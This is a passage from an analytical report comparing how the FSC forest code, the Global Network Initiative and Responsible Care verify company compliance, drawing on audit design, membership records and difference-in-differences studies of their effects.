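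The rules the FSC added were also more likely to cost companies money, while Judge-Lord and colleagues judged that many of the SFI's might even benefit them. In 2016, for example, the FSC required companies to leave the oldest surviving trees standing and to restore some old growth where it would naturally occur, which means giving up timber. The SFI asked companies to support conservation programmes for old growth but did not require them to identify or restore any. On workplace safety, the SFI required companies to commit in writing to obey federal law and to provide training in its rules. Such training costs something, but it may save a company money by preventing accidents.

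The SFI required a programme to protect threatened species at known sites, while the FSC's standard required a company to survey for vulnerable species or assume that they were present. This difference in wording can matter because a company that never looked for rare salamanders would have few known sites to protect under the SFI, but under the FSC it would have to manage the forest as if the salamanders were there.

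Judge-Lord and colleagues suggest that the two programmes serve different purposes. A company joins the FSC to show buyers that it is better than its competitors, which requires a label that critics trust. The SFI helps the industry improve its collective reputation and share costs such as training. On this account, the SFI has good reason to add rules as long as they are not expensive.

The US standard has become stricter again since the study. It now requires at least 10 per cent of every certified forest to be in a conservation area, more than 3.61 million acres in all, according to a release reproduced in Tree Frog Creative's *Forest Stewardship Council US Announces Revised Forest Stewardship Standard Approved*. A new regional rule covers the salvage of timber after natural disasters on the Pacific coast. The revision took seven years, and FSC (2026) gives certifiers and landowners until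 30 September 2027 to complete the change. It is too early to know whether the 10 per cent rule will last, because the first full round of audits under it has yet to finish.

### The intact-forest rule

The FSC's most ambitious attempt to tighten its rules concerned intact forest landscapes. These are unbroken areas of at least 500 square kilometres where satellite images show no sign of human activity. The world lost 7 per cent of them between 2000 and 2013, mostly in the tropics.

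Since 1998 the FSC had required companies to identify and maintain forests of high conservation value, but its rules for large landscapes were vague. In 2014, under pressure from Greenpeace and other international campaign groups, members passed Motion 65, which called for strict protection of intact forests. From January 2017, each company had to protect, by default, at least 80 per cent of the intact forest remaining in its certified area. A company with 200,000 hectares, of which 120,000 were intact, would have to protect 96,000 hectares, nearly half of its land.

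The FSC soon made exceptions. In 2018 it permitted limited industrial activity inside the protected core if the activity brought clear long-term benefits for conservation and local people. From 2021 the national standards for Russia, Cameroon, Gabon and the Republic of Congo allowed companies to protect only 50 or 30 per cent if they took other conservation measures, such as seeking legal protection for the area. No national standard could let a company shrink an intact forest below 500 square kilometres.

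ATIBT, a tropical timber trade association, said in *FSC GA* (2025) that some certified operators in the Congo Basin gave up certification because they could not meet the rule's threshold and stay profitable. ATIBT had campaigned to change the rule, so its account needs checking against other evidence.

Isman and three co-authors tested the claim with difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time in two groups. They compared about 200 concessions that were at least 30 per cent intact forest with about 3,200 that had none, in Canada, Russia, Brazil and the Congo Basin. If, for example, the share of certified concessions rose by 10 percentage points in the group without intact forest and by only 4 in the other, the researchers would attribute the 6-point gap to the rule, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

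Certification rose in both groups until 2015, then fell among the concessions with intact forest and kept rising among the others. Across all the countries, however, the estimated effect was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a fall of almost 13 percentage points to a rise of almost 3.

In Russia alone, the researchers estimated that the rule had reduced certification by 3 to 22 points by 2021. They call this evidence only suggestive. The two Russian groups had already begun to diverge between 2012 and 2013, before members passed the motion. The Russian result was also no longer significant when the researchers added concessions with smaller shares of intact forest, although the result for all countries then became significant in some years. In two cases, a company's certificate ended after auditors reported breaches of the new rule. The FSC probably lost some members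 because of the rule, but the data cannot establish how many.

The researchers then asked whether the rule protected the forests. They compared 58 concessions that were certified in 2013 with 531 that were not. They kept each concession in its original group even if it later joined or left, so that companies could not affect the result by choosing whether to stay. The table shows how much intact forest the concessions lost each year on average, as a percentage of the area in 2000.

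| Period | Certified in 2013 | Not certified in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2013, before the rule | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 2013–2016, debate and preparation | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 2016–2020, rule in force from 2017 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

After adjusting for factors including country and lease age, Isman and colleagues concluded that the rule had reduced the yearly loss by at least 0.7 percentage points. Most of the reduction appeared before the rule took effect, perhaps because companies plan their harvests years ahead.

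In the table, losses in the certified group fell by 0.9 points in the second period, while losses in the other group rose by 1.9. Much of the estimated benefit therefore depends on assuming that certified concessions would have suffered a similar rise without the rule. The maps include only one measurement from before 2014, so nobody can check whether the two groups had followed the same trend until then. The researchers also found no reduction in tree cover loss within the intact areas. One possible explanation is that companies built fewer roads, since a road can break up an intact landscape while removing few trees, but the study did not test this.

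In October 2025 FSC members voted by a large majority to replace the fixed threshold. A member from the northern half of the environmental chamber proposed the change in FSC's *Motion 45/2025* (2025), members from the economic North and the social South seconded it, and the conservation group WWF supported it. According to FSC slides (2026), companies will have to maintain the forest's ecological integrity and its social and cultural value, with "robust monitoring", instead of avoiding logging in core areas.

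Joeri Zwerts, the Utrecht University biologist who proposed the motion, argues that governments have already assigned these forests to logging. He says in Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* that if a certified company cannot work there, an uncertified company or illegal loggers will. The argument is strong where a government would quickly lease the land to someone else, but weaker where the forest is too remote to be worth logging without access to buyers who want the label. Isman and colleagues did not estimate the rule's total effect, which would have to include the forests of companies that left.

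The 80 per cent rule counts as deepening because it lasted through several rounds of yearly audits, but the FSC is now withdrawing it. The replacement removes a numerical limit and adds duties to monitor the forest and act on the results. How strict it is will depend on indicators still being developed. The FSC has approved interim rules for Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of Congo (FSC 2026). The parts on planning and on identifying intact forests took effect on 1 July 2026, and those on management and monitoring follow on 1 January 2027.

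### Effects on forests and wildlife

The best recent evidence on wildlife comes from *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024), a study that Zwerts led before proposing the motion. The team placed camera traps at 474 locations in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, pairing seven certified concessions with seven uncertified ones nearby. They matched the sampled areas for elevation and for distance from roads, rivers, settlements and protected areas. The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species.

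Cameras in the certified concessions recorded mammals 1.5 times as often as those in uncertified ones. The difference came from larger animals, as there was no difference for species under 10 kg. Species between 10 and 30 kg appeared 3.5 times as often, and those over 100 kg 2.7 times. Forest elephants, which are critically endangered, appeared 2.5 times as often. The certified forests also had fewer signs of hunting.

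Hunting is the likely explanation. Logging roads open remote forest to hunters, who prefer large animals, which breed slowly. Certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, provide workers with other food and employ rangers. The pattern in the photographs fits these measures well.

But the study compares the forests at one time and has no measurements from before certification. Companies that sought the label may already have had more elephants in their forests, or stricter managers. Fourteen concessions is also a small sample, although the researchers approached every certified company in the region and only one refused. The results are good evidence that certified forests in this region have more large mammals, but weaker evidence that certification is the whole reason.

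Evidence on tree cover is more mixed. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, matched villages in certified concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, with similar villages in uncertified ones. They estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and air pollution by 31 per cent between 2000 and 2008. But Isman cites several studies that found small or no significant differences between certified and uncertified forests, including one on forest degradation in Sweden and another on deforestation in the Peruvian Amazon.

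The FSC's annual report highlights a newer study by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko, who used data on 70 countries from 2000 to 2021. They found that certification helped to maintain or increase forest cover, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries. National figures are less convincing than a comparison of similar concessions, because a country that certifies more forest may also be improving its laws or planting more trees.

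Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. A company that fells a few trees per hectare can leave the canopy almost complete whether or not it is certified, so satellites may detect no difference. Satellites also cannot count elephants, so they could miss a benefit to wildlife in a region where certification has little effect on deforestation. This is a reason not to judge the code on tree cover alone, although a null result would still count against it because it also promises to limit damage to the forest itself.

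### Weak audits and false claims

The FSC required outside audits from the start, but Isman found that certifiers differed considerably in how strictly they applied the same standard. The study used the published audit reports of forests that held a certificate at some point between 2015 and 2019. Forest managers were willing to pay substantially more for a lenient certifier. In Isman's model, raising the minimum strictness improves certified forests but drives some owners out of the programme, so beyond a certain point the average quality of all forests falls.

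Satellite images provide a direct check on how well auditors apply the intact-forest rule. By 2020, 15 of the 58 concessions that were certified in 2013 had lost more than 20 per cent of the intact forest on the previous map. Nine of the 15 appeared to have broken even the relaxed rule of 2018, yet the available audit reports for those nine recorded no major breach connected with intact forest. This suggests that auditors can miss damage that is visible from space, but it does not prove nine audit failures, because some of the losses may have occurred outside the certified part of a concession and some companies had left the programme.

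In one case that auditors did catch, a certifier recorded logging in intact forest as a minor breach in 2017 and raised it to a major one after more clear-cutting. The certifier learned of the damage from documents and campaigners' reports, not from its own field visits or satellite images. The company kept its certificate by updating its plans and procedures, and it did not have to compensate for the forest it had cut. An audit in 2019 found harvesting in intact forest elsewhere in the same concession, and the certifier again accepted new paperwork as a correction.

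Companies can also make false claims after the timber leaves the forest. Suppose a sawmill buys 100 cubic metres of certified logs and sells 150 cubic metres of certified planks. Its auditor sees only the sawmill's records, which the owner may have falsified. To expose the fraud, someone must compare those records with the ones kept by its suppliers and customers. The FSC does this when it investigates high-risk supply chains, including one for birch plywood, but not routinely for all 68,000 chain-of-custody certificates.

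Such problems have cost the FSC some of its early support. Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018, saying it no longer trusted the code alone to protect forests consistently. In a 2021 report, *Destruction: Certified*, it criticised certification schemes for forests and farm products more broadly. The same year, the investigative group Earthsight published an open letter whose title called the FSC "no longer fit for purpose". Greenpeace had helped win the intact-forest rule four years before it left, so the environmental chamber lost one of its strongest advocates of strict limits. WWF stayed and later backed the motion to replace the threshold.

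The FSC has responded with more checks and new technology. In 2025 it continued a programme to keep Russian timber out of its supply chains and strengthen audits in China and Turkey. It brought together certifiers working in China for a meeting in Beijing on how to detect fraud, and ran a campaign to recruit auditors, because certifiers needed more of them. It also launched FSC Trace, a platform that records transactions between certificate holders, and a tool that lets forest managers add the boundaries of their forests to a public map.

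These measures have deepened verification less than they might seem to. In Panama, members passed Motion 30, asking the FSC to plan a digital system to track volumes and to evaluate whether every certificate holder should adopt it. The motion does not yet require them to. A compulsory system would be a major change because a computer could then compare the sawmill's purchases and sales with its trading partners' records.

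Another reform, the FSC's Remedy Framework, gives companies with a history of destroying forests or harming local communities a way to make amends, with outside verification. At a forum in Jakarta in June 2025, people from affected communities and other participants urged the FSC to speed up the process. The framework adds a consequence for past harm that an ordinary audit does not impose. But it also lets companies with bad records return to the FSC, so its value depends on how much they must repair first.

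The FSC's policy on who may associate with it also covers uncertified land. A company that holds a certificate for one forest may not destroy areas of high conservation value in its other forests. However, certifiers do not directly audit the uncertified forests, so they are less likely to discover a breach there.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025 the FSC had certified 171.4 million hectares, 7.4 per cent more than a year before. The total was once about 198 million hectares, judging by FSC's *Facts & Figures* (2019), which put Europe's 99.8 million hectares at 50.4 per cent of it. Much of the later fall probably reflects the loss of Russia, where the FSC suspended trade in certified timber after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If so, the fall is weak evidence of how companies elsewhere view the rules.

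The larger gap is in the tropics. Only 13.5 million certified hectares are tropical forest, about 8 per cent of the total, although logging concessions cover more than a quarter of the world's remaining tropical forests. But the certified tropical area grew by 7.3 per cent in 2025, and FSC Africa's *History of FSC* reports that Africa's certified area increased from about 9 million hectares in 2020 to 11.2 million in December 2025.

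Certification rules cover only a small share of intact forest. Regional studies that the FSC commissioned after a 2017 motion found, according to ATIBT, that certified concessions contained between 0.6 and 7 per cent of the intact forest in the surrounding landscapes. Even if every certified company had complied fully with the 80 per cent rule, loggers, farmers and governments would still have decided the future of nearly all the forest outside those concessions. Stricter rules could make the certified share even smaller. Zwerts, van der Linde and colleagues (2024) warned in *Feasibility and effectiveness of global intact forest landscape protection through forest certification* that the protection requirements might slow the growth of the certified area.

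The FSC has also begun to revise the international principles and criteria behind every national standard. It wants the new version to be easier to use and to define what certification should achieve in the forest, so that researchers can measure the results. Members passed separate motions in 2025 to simplify the rules and to strengthen protection of high conservation values. Those aims may conflict when national groups rewrite their indicators, because a shorter standard gives auditors fewer specific requirements to enforce.

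## The Global Network Initiative: independent assessment behind closed doors

Like the FSC, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) planned for outside checks from the start. Forest certifiers publish summaries of their audits, but the GNI keeps its assessors' reports confidential and publishes mainly its board's conclusions. Outsiders can follow changes to the assessment process because its rules are public, but they learn much less about the findings.

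### Origins in China

In the mid-2000s, American internet companies drew heavy criticism for helping China's government censor and monitor its citizens. Yahoo's Chinese business had given the authorities account details of the journalist Shi Tao, who was sentenced in 2005 to ten years in prison for sending a summary of a censorship order to a foreign website. Microsoft took down a Chinese journalist's blog, and in January 2006 Google launched a Chinese search engine that left out results the government banned. Congress held a hearing the next month, and some members proposed laws against such cooperation.

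The companies replied that they had to obey local law. A company that refused alone also risked losing the market to a competitor, so all three stood to gain from common rules. The problem extended beyond China. The book chapter *The Global Network Initiative* describes a growing risk that technology companies would become complicit in censorship and surveillance, particularly where the rule of law is weak. Aung (2025), in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, counts 22 founding members of the initiative in 2008.

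### Rules for answering a government

A company can follow the GNI's principles and still carry out a censorship order. The GNI's *Assessment FAQ* says companies should obey the law wherever they operate and also respect international human rights. Where the two conflict, companies should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm. According to a legal commentary on FindLaw, the initiative acknowledged through similar wording in its principles that it would try to reduce the effects of censorship but could not always prevent it.

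If the police in some country order a video service to remove a film of a protest and identify the person who posted it, the service should ask for the order in writing, with its legal basis, and expect the police to follow their own country's procedures. It should also read the order narrowly, for example by blocking the film only in that country and handing over the account holder's name but not private messages. If the order seems to conflict with national or international law, the service should be prepared to seek clarification, ask human rights bodies for help or go to court.

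Some of the protection has to come earlier. The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* call for a human rights impact assessment when a company's routine checks reveal a risk, for example before it enters a country with weak privacy protections. The video service might then decide to store no user data there, making it harder for the police to seize any.

These duties are mostly procedural, like the practices in the first Responsible Care codes. If the country's law is repressive but clear, and the police follow it, the service may take every step correctly and still have to give them the protester's name.

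The Global Network Initiative has slightly weakened its wording on freedom of expression. In an earlier text, *GNI Principles*, companies promised to "respect and protect" their users' freedom of expression. In the current version, *The GNI Principles*, they promise to "respect and work to protect" it. The newer phrase is more realistic, since no company can guarantee protection against a state, but it commits companies only to making an effort. The change has probably made little practical difference. The initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* still quotes the older phrase.

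### How an assessment works

The GNI accredits the organisations that may carry out assessments and had accredited 13 by the end of 2024, according to its *GNI Annual Report 2024*. Assessors must follow a policy on gifts and may not take a job with a company for 12 months after assessing it. The company being assessed chooses an assessor from this pool, negotiates the fee and pays it. If another member doubts the assessor's independence, the board decides the matter by a simple majority.

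The Global Network Initiative's toolkit divides the assessment into two parts. The process review covers a company's systems and policies. It includes questions about who in senior management is responsible for human rights, how staff escalate a difficult demand, and whether the company requires governments to put their orders in writing. The company may draft most of the answers, but the assessor checks them against documents and interviews and remains responsible for the report.

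The second part uses case studies, usually eight, to test whether the company follows its policies in practice. At least two should concern freedom of expression, two privacy and two the company's own risk checks. Non-company members suggest cases, but the company and its assessor make the final choice. If they reject a suggestion, the assessor must explain why in the report.

Eight cases are very few for a company that receives thousands of government requests a year. Because the cases are not picked at random, assessors cannot use them to estimate how often the company responds well. The cases can still help assessors see how it handled its hardest problems, which a random sample would probably miss.

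A company can keep a good deal from its assessor. The law may forbid it to reveal a secret surveillance order. It may also withhold material to protect users' privacy, contracts, trade secrets or attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential. Privilege could cover some of the most revealing documents, because lawyers often decide how to answer a government. At Verizon, according to Anjum, a team of attorneys runs the human rights programme. Assessors must state whether they had enough access and identify any withheld material that affected their work.

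The company then has two opportunities to correct the draft report and remove confidential information. Information that is not already public can stay in the report only with the company's permission.

Until 2024 the board reviewed each report itself, but now a task force reviews it first. The GNI picks the task force's members at random from a committee open to any member organisation that accepts the training and confidentiality rules. Reviewers have three weeks to read the report on a secure website, where they cannot download or print it. They then question the company and the assessor for at least an hour, but the assessor may not reveal anything that the report leaves out.

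The toolkit's voting form is based on a task force of 12, with six company representatives, three from campaign groups, two academics and one investor. The company under assessment does not vote. A favourable finding needs two-thirds of the task force and at least half of each group, so it takes eight votes, including at least two campaigners, one academic and the investor. Companies therefore cannot approve another company without support from the other groups, and the investor alone could block the finding. The board makes the final decision.

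Both bodies require the company to show "a good faith effort to implement the GNI Principles with improvement over time". This standard allows for differences in companies' size and business, and a company can mishandle some demands and still meet it. The FSC's fixed deadlines for correcting breaches leave its certifiers less discretion. The requirement to improve also favours companies that start with weak procedures, since these are easy to improve.

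If an assessor finds a serious problem, the company must draw up a plan to correct it, with a timetable. The board can also place a company under special review for 120 days, extend the review and finally end its membership.

The GNI publishes the board's decision on each company and some general lessons, and anonymizes most of the case studies. Each company must also report publicly on its assessment within six months, in a format of its choice. A company that announces its result early must avoid terms such as "compliance" and "pass", which would suggest a stricter test than the board applied.

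### The results of five cycles

The founding companies took more than five years to complete their first full assessment. In April 2012 the Global Network Initiative (2012) announced that assessors had reviewed the companies' policies and procedures. A review of specific cases followed, and in January 2014 the board published its decision. All three companies were making good-faith efforts, according to the headline of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global Network Initiative report on Google, Microsoft, Yahoo!*.

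That year the board began a strategic review of the initiative, with Samway, Yahoo's former representative, as its consultant. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Strategic Review* (2015), the board merged the reviews of policies and cases into a single assessment every other year and began requiring each company to report publicly within six months. Other changes concerned fundraising, shared learning and lobbying governments on human rights.

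| Cycle | Companies | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | Google, Microsoft and Yahoo | All favourable |
| 2015/16 | Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo | All favourable |
| 2018/19 | Four internet companies, six telecoms operators and one equipment maker | All favourable |
| 2021/22 | Eleven companies, including BT and Ericsson for the first time | All favourable |
| 2024–26 | Fourteen or 15 planned, six completed in 2025 | Details of the 2026 assessments due in 2027 |

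In the second cycle the board called the companies "compliant", but the Global Network Initiative explained that this meant only that they were making good-faith efforts and improving. The third cycle added seven telecoms companies, including Vodafone, Orange and Nokia, according to the initiative's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles*. The resulting public report ran to 115 pages and appeared in eight languages, according to Media Rights Agenda's *GNI Publishes Assessment Report of Member Companies*. The fourth cycle also ended in favourable decisions, and the initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* notes that much of the evidence was confidential.

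The board reached 30 favourable decisions in four cycles, and no company is publicly known to have failed. If each assessment had carried an independent 10 per cent risk of failure, the chance of 30 successes in a row would have been about 4 per cent. The risks were not independent, because Google and Microsoft account for eight of the 30 decisions, but the record still suggests that a company that prepares for an assessment has little reason to fear the result. Companies that would fail may stay out of the initiative. The board may also prefer to keep a weak member and press it to improve, as Canada's chemical association did.

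Anjum reports that in the fifth cycle Zoom, assessed for the first time, was praised for handling government requests systematically and advised to set up a human rights function under a senior manager. The African telecoms operator MTN had a well-designed guide to digital rights but was advised to simplify it for regional staff who were not experts. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was advised to write down standard procedures so that it responds consistently to governments in different countries. These recommendations concern basic parts of the GNI's guidelines, yet a company can meet the test before it has all those parts in place.

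Google, Meta and Verizon also completed assessments in 2025, Google for the fifth time. Anjum describes how the older members have built the principles into their management. At Meta, for example, two senior executives share responsibility for human rights, and staff can take a problem up to the chief executive. These arrangements are better evidence of lasting change inside a company than a new policy document, although they do not show how often the executives refuse a government's demands.

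### Two resignations and the case for confidentiality

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, left the GNI in October 2013, three months before the first results. It had helped write the founding principles and had been a member since the launch. After Edward Snowden revealed secret US surveillance programmes, EFF concluded that member companies could not speak freely about what the government required of them, and that even an independent audit would not uncover security weaknesses a government had secretly introduced. EFF would therefore no longer sign joint statements or vouch for the assessments.

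EFF objected that a company could cooperate fully with an assessor and still have to hide the facts that mattered most. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith. It acknowledged that many in the industry disliked the surveillance, and thought the GNI could still be useful as a forum.

The Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University's Stern School of Business resigned in early 2016 for different reasons. The GNI was preparing to admit companies from the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue, a group of operators and equipment makers with its own principles. Labowitz and Posner (2016) argued in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* that this was premature and that the GNI lacked the money, staff, governance and shared vision it needed. They called for a "credible and transparent system" for judging companies. They had concluded that the board and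 members had too little interest in these questions.

The telecoms companies gave grounds for concern. An operator has masts, cables and staff in each country where it works and needs a government licence, so it may find a government order harder to resist than a website based abroad would. Members of the Telecoms Industry Dialogue (2013) promised in their principles to assess human rights risks only as far as domestic law and licence conditions allowed. The GNI admitted them anyway, and seven took part in the next assessment cycle.

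The Global Network Initiative argues that confidentiality improves the assessments because companies share more when they know their accounts will stay private, and the board can then discuss sensitive demands from particular countries. This argument is reasonable, because if an operator publicly described how it had delayed an order from a security service, the service might punish its local employees. Campaigners in these discussions can also ask questions that companies would never answer frankly in public.

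However, this argument does not resolve EFF's objection, because a promise of confidentiality does not help when the law forbids a company to tell even its assessor. It also does not fully resolve the concern of Labowitz and Posner, who wanted the public to be able to trust the companies, because outsiders still have to rely on the board's word. The GNI could publish the votes on each company, or the number of proposed cases that the company and its assessor turned down, without endangering anyone. It has already published the toolkit, which at least lets outsiders judge the method.

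A more recent possible conflict of interest arose in 2024, when the GNI began charging companies to arrange consultations, including one for an international company operating in Myanmar. The GNI describes these as a new source of revenue. They may give human rights groups useful access to companies, but they could also make the GNI more reluctant to offend a client that is also a member awaiting assessment.

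### Growth and depth since 2008

The GNI has grown far more than it has deepened. In 2025 it had 125 members, nearly six times the original number. Its principles now cover new kinds of business, with companies ranging from social networks to mobile operators, cloud providers and equipment makers. Nokia and Ericsson, for example, sell network equipment and rarely receive demands for user data, so their assessments can concentrate on how they check government customers before a sale.

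Despite this growth, some companies have left. Telefónica and Millicom took part in the third cycle but not the fourth, and BT and Vodafone in the fourth but not the fifth. The lists do not include reasons. A company that leaves need not become less open, because it may keep its old policies. Solis, writing for the research programme Ranking Digital Rights, found that only three of 12 large telecoms companies disclosed how many network shutdown orders they had received: the GNI members MTN and Telenor, and Telefónica.

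The demands on companies have changed little. The principles still cover freedom of expression and privacy, and the board still asks whether companies are acting in good faith and improving. The GNI's new guidance on applying the principles to AI interprets existing duties but does not set a measurable limit, such as a maximum time for telling users that a government has obtained their data.

Verification deepened most between 2012 and 2015, when the promised assessments began and then became a regular requirement for every company. That increase has lasted through five cycles, but the intervals between assessments have lengthened. In 2015 the board called for an assessment every two years, and the current rule is every two to three years. Microsoft, Nokia and Ericsson took part in the 2021/22 cycle and then waited until 2026 for their next assessment. For companies in the last group, the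 Global Network Initiative's timetable for the fifth cycle also left a one-year gap, from October 2021 to September 2022, from which assessors would take cases only by exception.

The 2024 reforms brought more members into the review and gave assessors guidance for different types of company. They also allowed assessors to take account of independent audits conducted under other laws. This may avoid duplicate work, but it adds to the GNI's checks only if assessors use the time they save to examine something else. The staggered assessments have run late. Aung expected all of them to be complete by the end of 2025, but several took place in 2026.

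Public disclosure increased in 2015, when companies became required to report, and the long public report on the third assessment cycle gave outsiders more to read. Since then the gains have been less clear. The GNI now publishes its findings in a section of its annual report, and the report covering 2025 did not appear until November 2026.

Sanctions have changed the least. The board can require a correction, order a special review or expel a company, but it has not publicly ordered a special review or expelled a company. It may have obtained changes through private pressure, as the American chemical association tried to do before 2002, but outsiders cannot check this.

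### Companies outside the initiative

Apple, Amazon, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) have apparently never joined, as none of them appears on any of the five lists of companies for assessment. They control large stores of personal data or important channels for speech, so a large part of the industry remains outside the code.

AppLogic Networks, the newest company member, joined in November after a year as an observer (Legorreta, 2026, *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency*). It was formerly Sandvine, a maker of equipment for inspecting internet traffic. In 2024 the US government restricted exports to Sandvine because it had supplied Egypt's government with technology for mass web monitoring and censorship. The company has since changed owners and promised to concentrate on democracies.

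If those promises are genuine, the GNI may help the company keep them. But adverse selection is also a risk. Observers are not assessed, and a new member first reports on its own progress, so AppLogic can benefit from membership well before an independent assessor examines it.

Google, Meta and Microsoft develop advanced AI models and have belonged to the GNI for years. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear on the fifth-cycle list, and none is known to have joined since. In 2025 Anthropic joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which deals with terrorist use of online services, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). The GNI deals with pressure from governments. Its principles would apply if a government ordered a member to hand over a user's conversations or make its chatbot avoid a political subject, but they would not help the member decide whether a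 new model was too dangerous to release.

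## Third-party verification: what is checked, by whom and who pays

All three codes now use third-party verification, a check by a body that is neither the company nor the association that runs the code. These checks can differ greatly. At a chemical plant, one auditor might read only the company's procedure for inspecting solvent tanks and its records of past inspections, while another might measure how much solvent had leaked. A plant with careful records and a leaking tank would satisfy the first auditor.

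Such designs differ in what the auditor examines, who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who sees the findings. The table compares the American version of Responsible Care, the FSC's forest certificates and the GNI.

| | Responsible Care (US) | FSC | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The management system, at headquarters and a sample of plants | The management of the forest, against detailed indicators | Policies, and usually eight case studies |
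| Who chooses the auditor | The company, from approved firms | The company, from approved certifiers | The company, from an accredited pool |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company |
| What the public sees | Whether the company holds a certificate, and some performance figures | A summary of each audit | The board's decision, and a report that the company writes |

FSC certifiers come closest to checking results, since they visit the forest and can see whether loggers left the oldest trees standing. Canada's Responsible Care verification teams include industry experts, so their reviews fall between peer review and third-party verification.

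### What an auditor can see

The argument that verification makes a code effective has three premises: auditors can observe the conduct that matters, they report it truthfully, and someone with power over the company acts on the report. If any of these is false, an audit will probably cost the company money and change little else.

Auditors can miss serious faults, partly because they see only a sample of plants. A chemical firm with 50 plants must have at least eight of them audited. If one plant has a serious fault and the auditor picks eight at random, the audit has a 16 per cent chance of including that plant. Over three rounds of audits, or about nine years, the chance rises to 41 per cent. An auditor who knows which plants are most dangerous will do better by visiting those.

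The law may also prevent verifiers from seeing the conduct they are meant to check, as when a government forbids a GNI member to reveal a surveillance order. Some damage is visible only from a distance, and the FSC's certifiers seem to have missed losses of intact forest that appeared on satellite maps.

### Certification after 2005

Responsible Care offers an unusually good test of the whole argument because the American association made certification compulsory only for its members, while chemical plants outside the association faced the same federal laws and much the same markets. Researchers treat 2005 as the first year of the new system.

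Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions, on average.

Like Isman and colleagues in their study of the FSC's intact-forest rule, they used difference-in-differences. An earlier draft with the same title (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013) gives the raw figures. The average member plant released about 190,000 pounds of listed chemicals into the air each year before 2005 and about 120,000 afterwards. Emissions from the average plant outside the association also fell, from 98,000 pounds to 80,000. Subtracting the outsiders' fall of 18,000 pounds from the members' fall of 70,000 gives an estimated reduction from certification of 52,000 pounds a year, or 58,000 using unrounded figures.

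The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful here because member plants polluted far more to begin with. If every plant in the country cut its emissions by a third, member plants would cut more pounds than outside plants even if the audits did nothing. Vidovic and colleagues therefore also compared percentage changes. Emissions fell by about 46 per cent at a typical member plant and 50 per cent at a typical outside plant, a difference that was not statistically significant.

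The draft also included models that adjusted for government inspections, local air quality and permanent differences between plants. Certification seemed to reduce emissions by about 27,600 pounds a year per plant, but the estimate was significant only at the weak 10 per cent level and depended on which model was used. There was again no significant average effect in proportional terms.

According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for similar non-member plants, nobody can tell how much of that cut the audits caused.

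An average of roughly zero could still hide a benefit at some plants or in some years. The most suggestive result in the 2013 draft is that members' emissions fell by about 21 per cent relative to outsiders' between 2005 and 2010, a statistically significant change. However, members had done slightly worse than outsiders in 2005, so their gain since the years before certification was only about 12 per cent. The late improvement also coincided with the recession, when demand for some chemicals may have fallen more than for others. It might be a delayed effect of the audits, but two years of data from a deep slump are weak evidence for that.

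### Accidents under certification

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant average effect on accidents.

Serious accidents are rare, though, which makes this a weaker test. Li and colleagues' 2014 version of the study, which had a larger sample, included only 150 accidents in almost 22,000 plant-years (one plant observed for one year). Member plants had about 0.8 accidents a year per 100 plants. In an appendix, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) estimate that certification in a similar sample added 0.09 accidents per 100 plants, with a plausible range from a reduction of 0.46 to an increase of 0.64. These results therefore don't rule out that certification prevented half of members' accidents.

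The appendix contains a few hints of a benefit. In 2009 member plants had significantly fewer accidents than the model predicted. But the 2014 version records no accidents at member plants in that year or in 2004, before certification became compulsory. Accidents are so rare that a year without any can easily be luck. In a separate model, based on the one Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had used for the code's early years, members had fewer accidents than outsiders between 2005 and 2010 but not in the decade before. That difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The researchers found no significant average effect on injuries or hospital admissions either.

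Both studies lacked membership lists for 2002 to 2004, which Li and colleagues report the association refused to supply despite repeated calls and emails. Both counted firms listed in 2001 and 2005 as members throughout. Members had also known since June 2002 that audits were coming. If they fixed problems in advance, those improvements would be counted before certification, and the studies would understate the audits' effect.

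The studies also do not separate the effect of auditing from the effects of other changes, because the association required members to adopt a new management system, publish performance figures and hire auditors at the same time. Unlike King and Lenox, the 2013 draft did not weight chemicals by toxicity, so it would have missed a switch to less toxic ones.

### Why the certificates may have changed so little

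The most likely explanation for the emissions result is that auditors checked management systems rather than emissions, so a company could pass with a modest goal and a well-run system for reaching it.

Li and colleagues propose a different explanation for the findings on accidents, which is that companies already have strong reasons to prevent them, so an auditor adds little pressure. In 2014 they suggested that certification helps where a code has been failing, as with pollution, and does little where the code already works. But their evidence on pollution came from the 2013 draft of a study whose published version does not support their suggestion.

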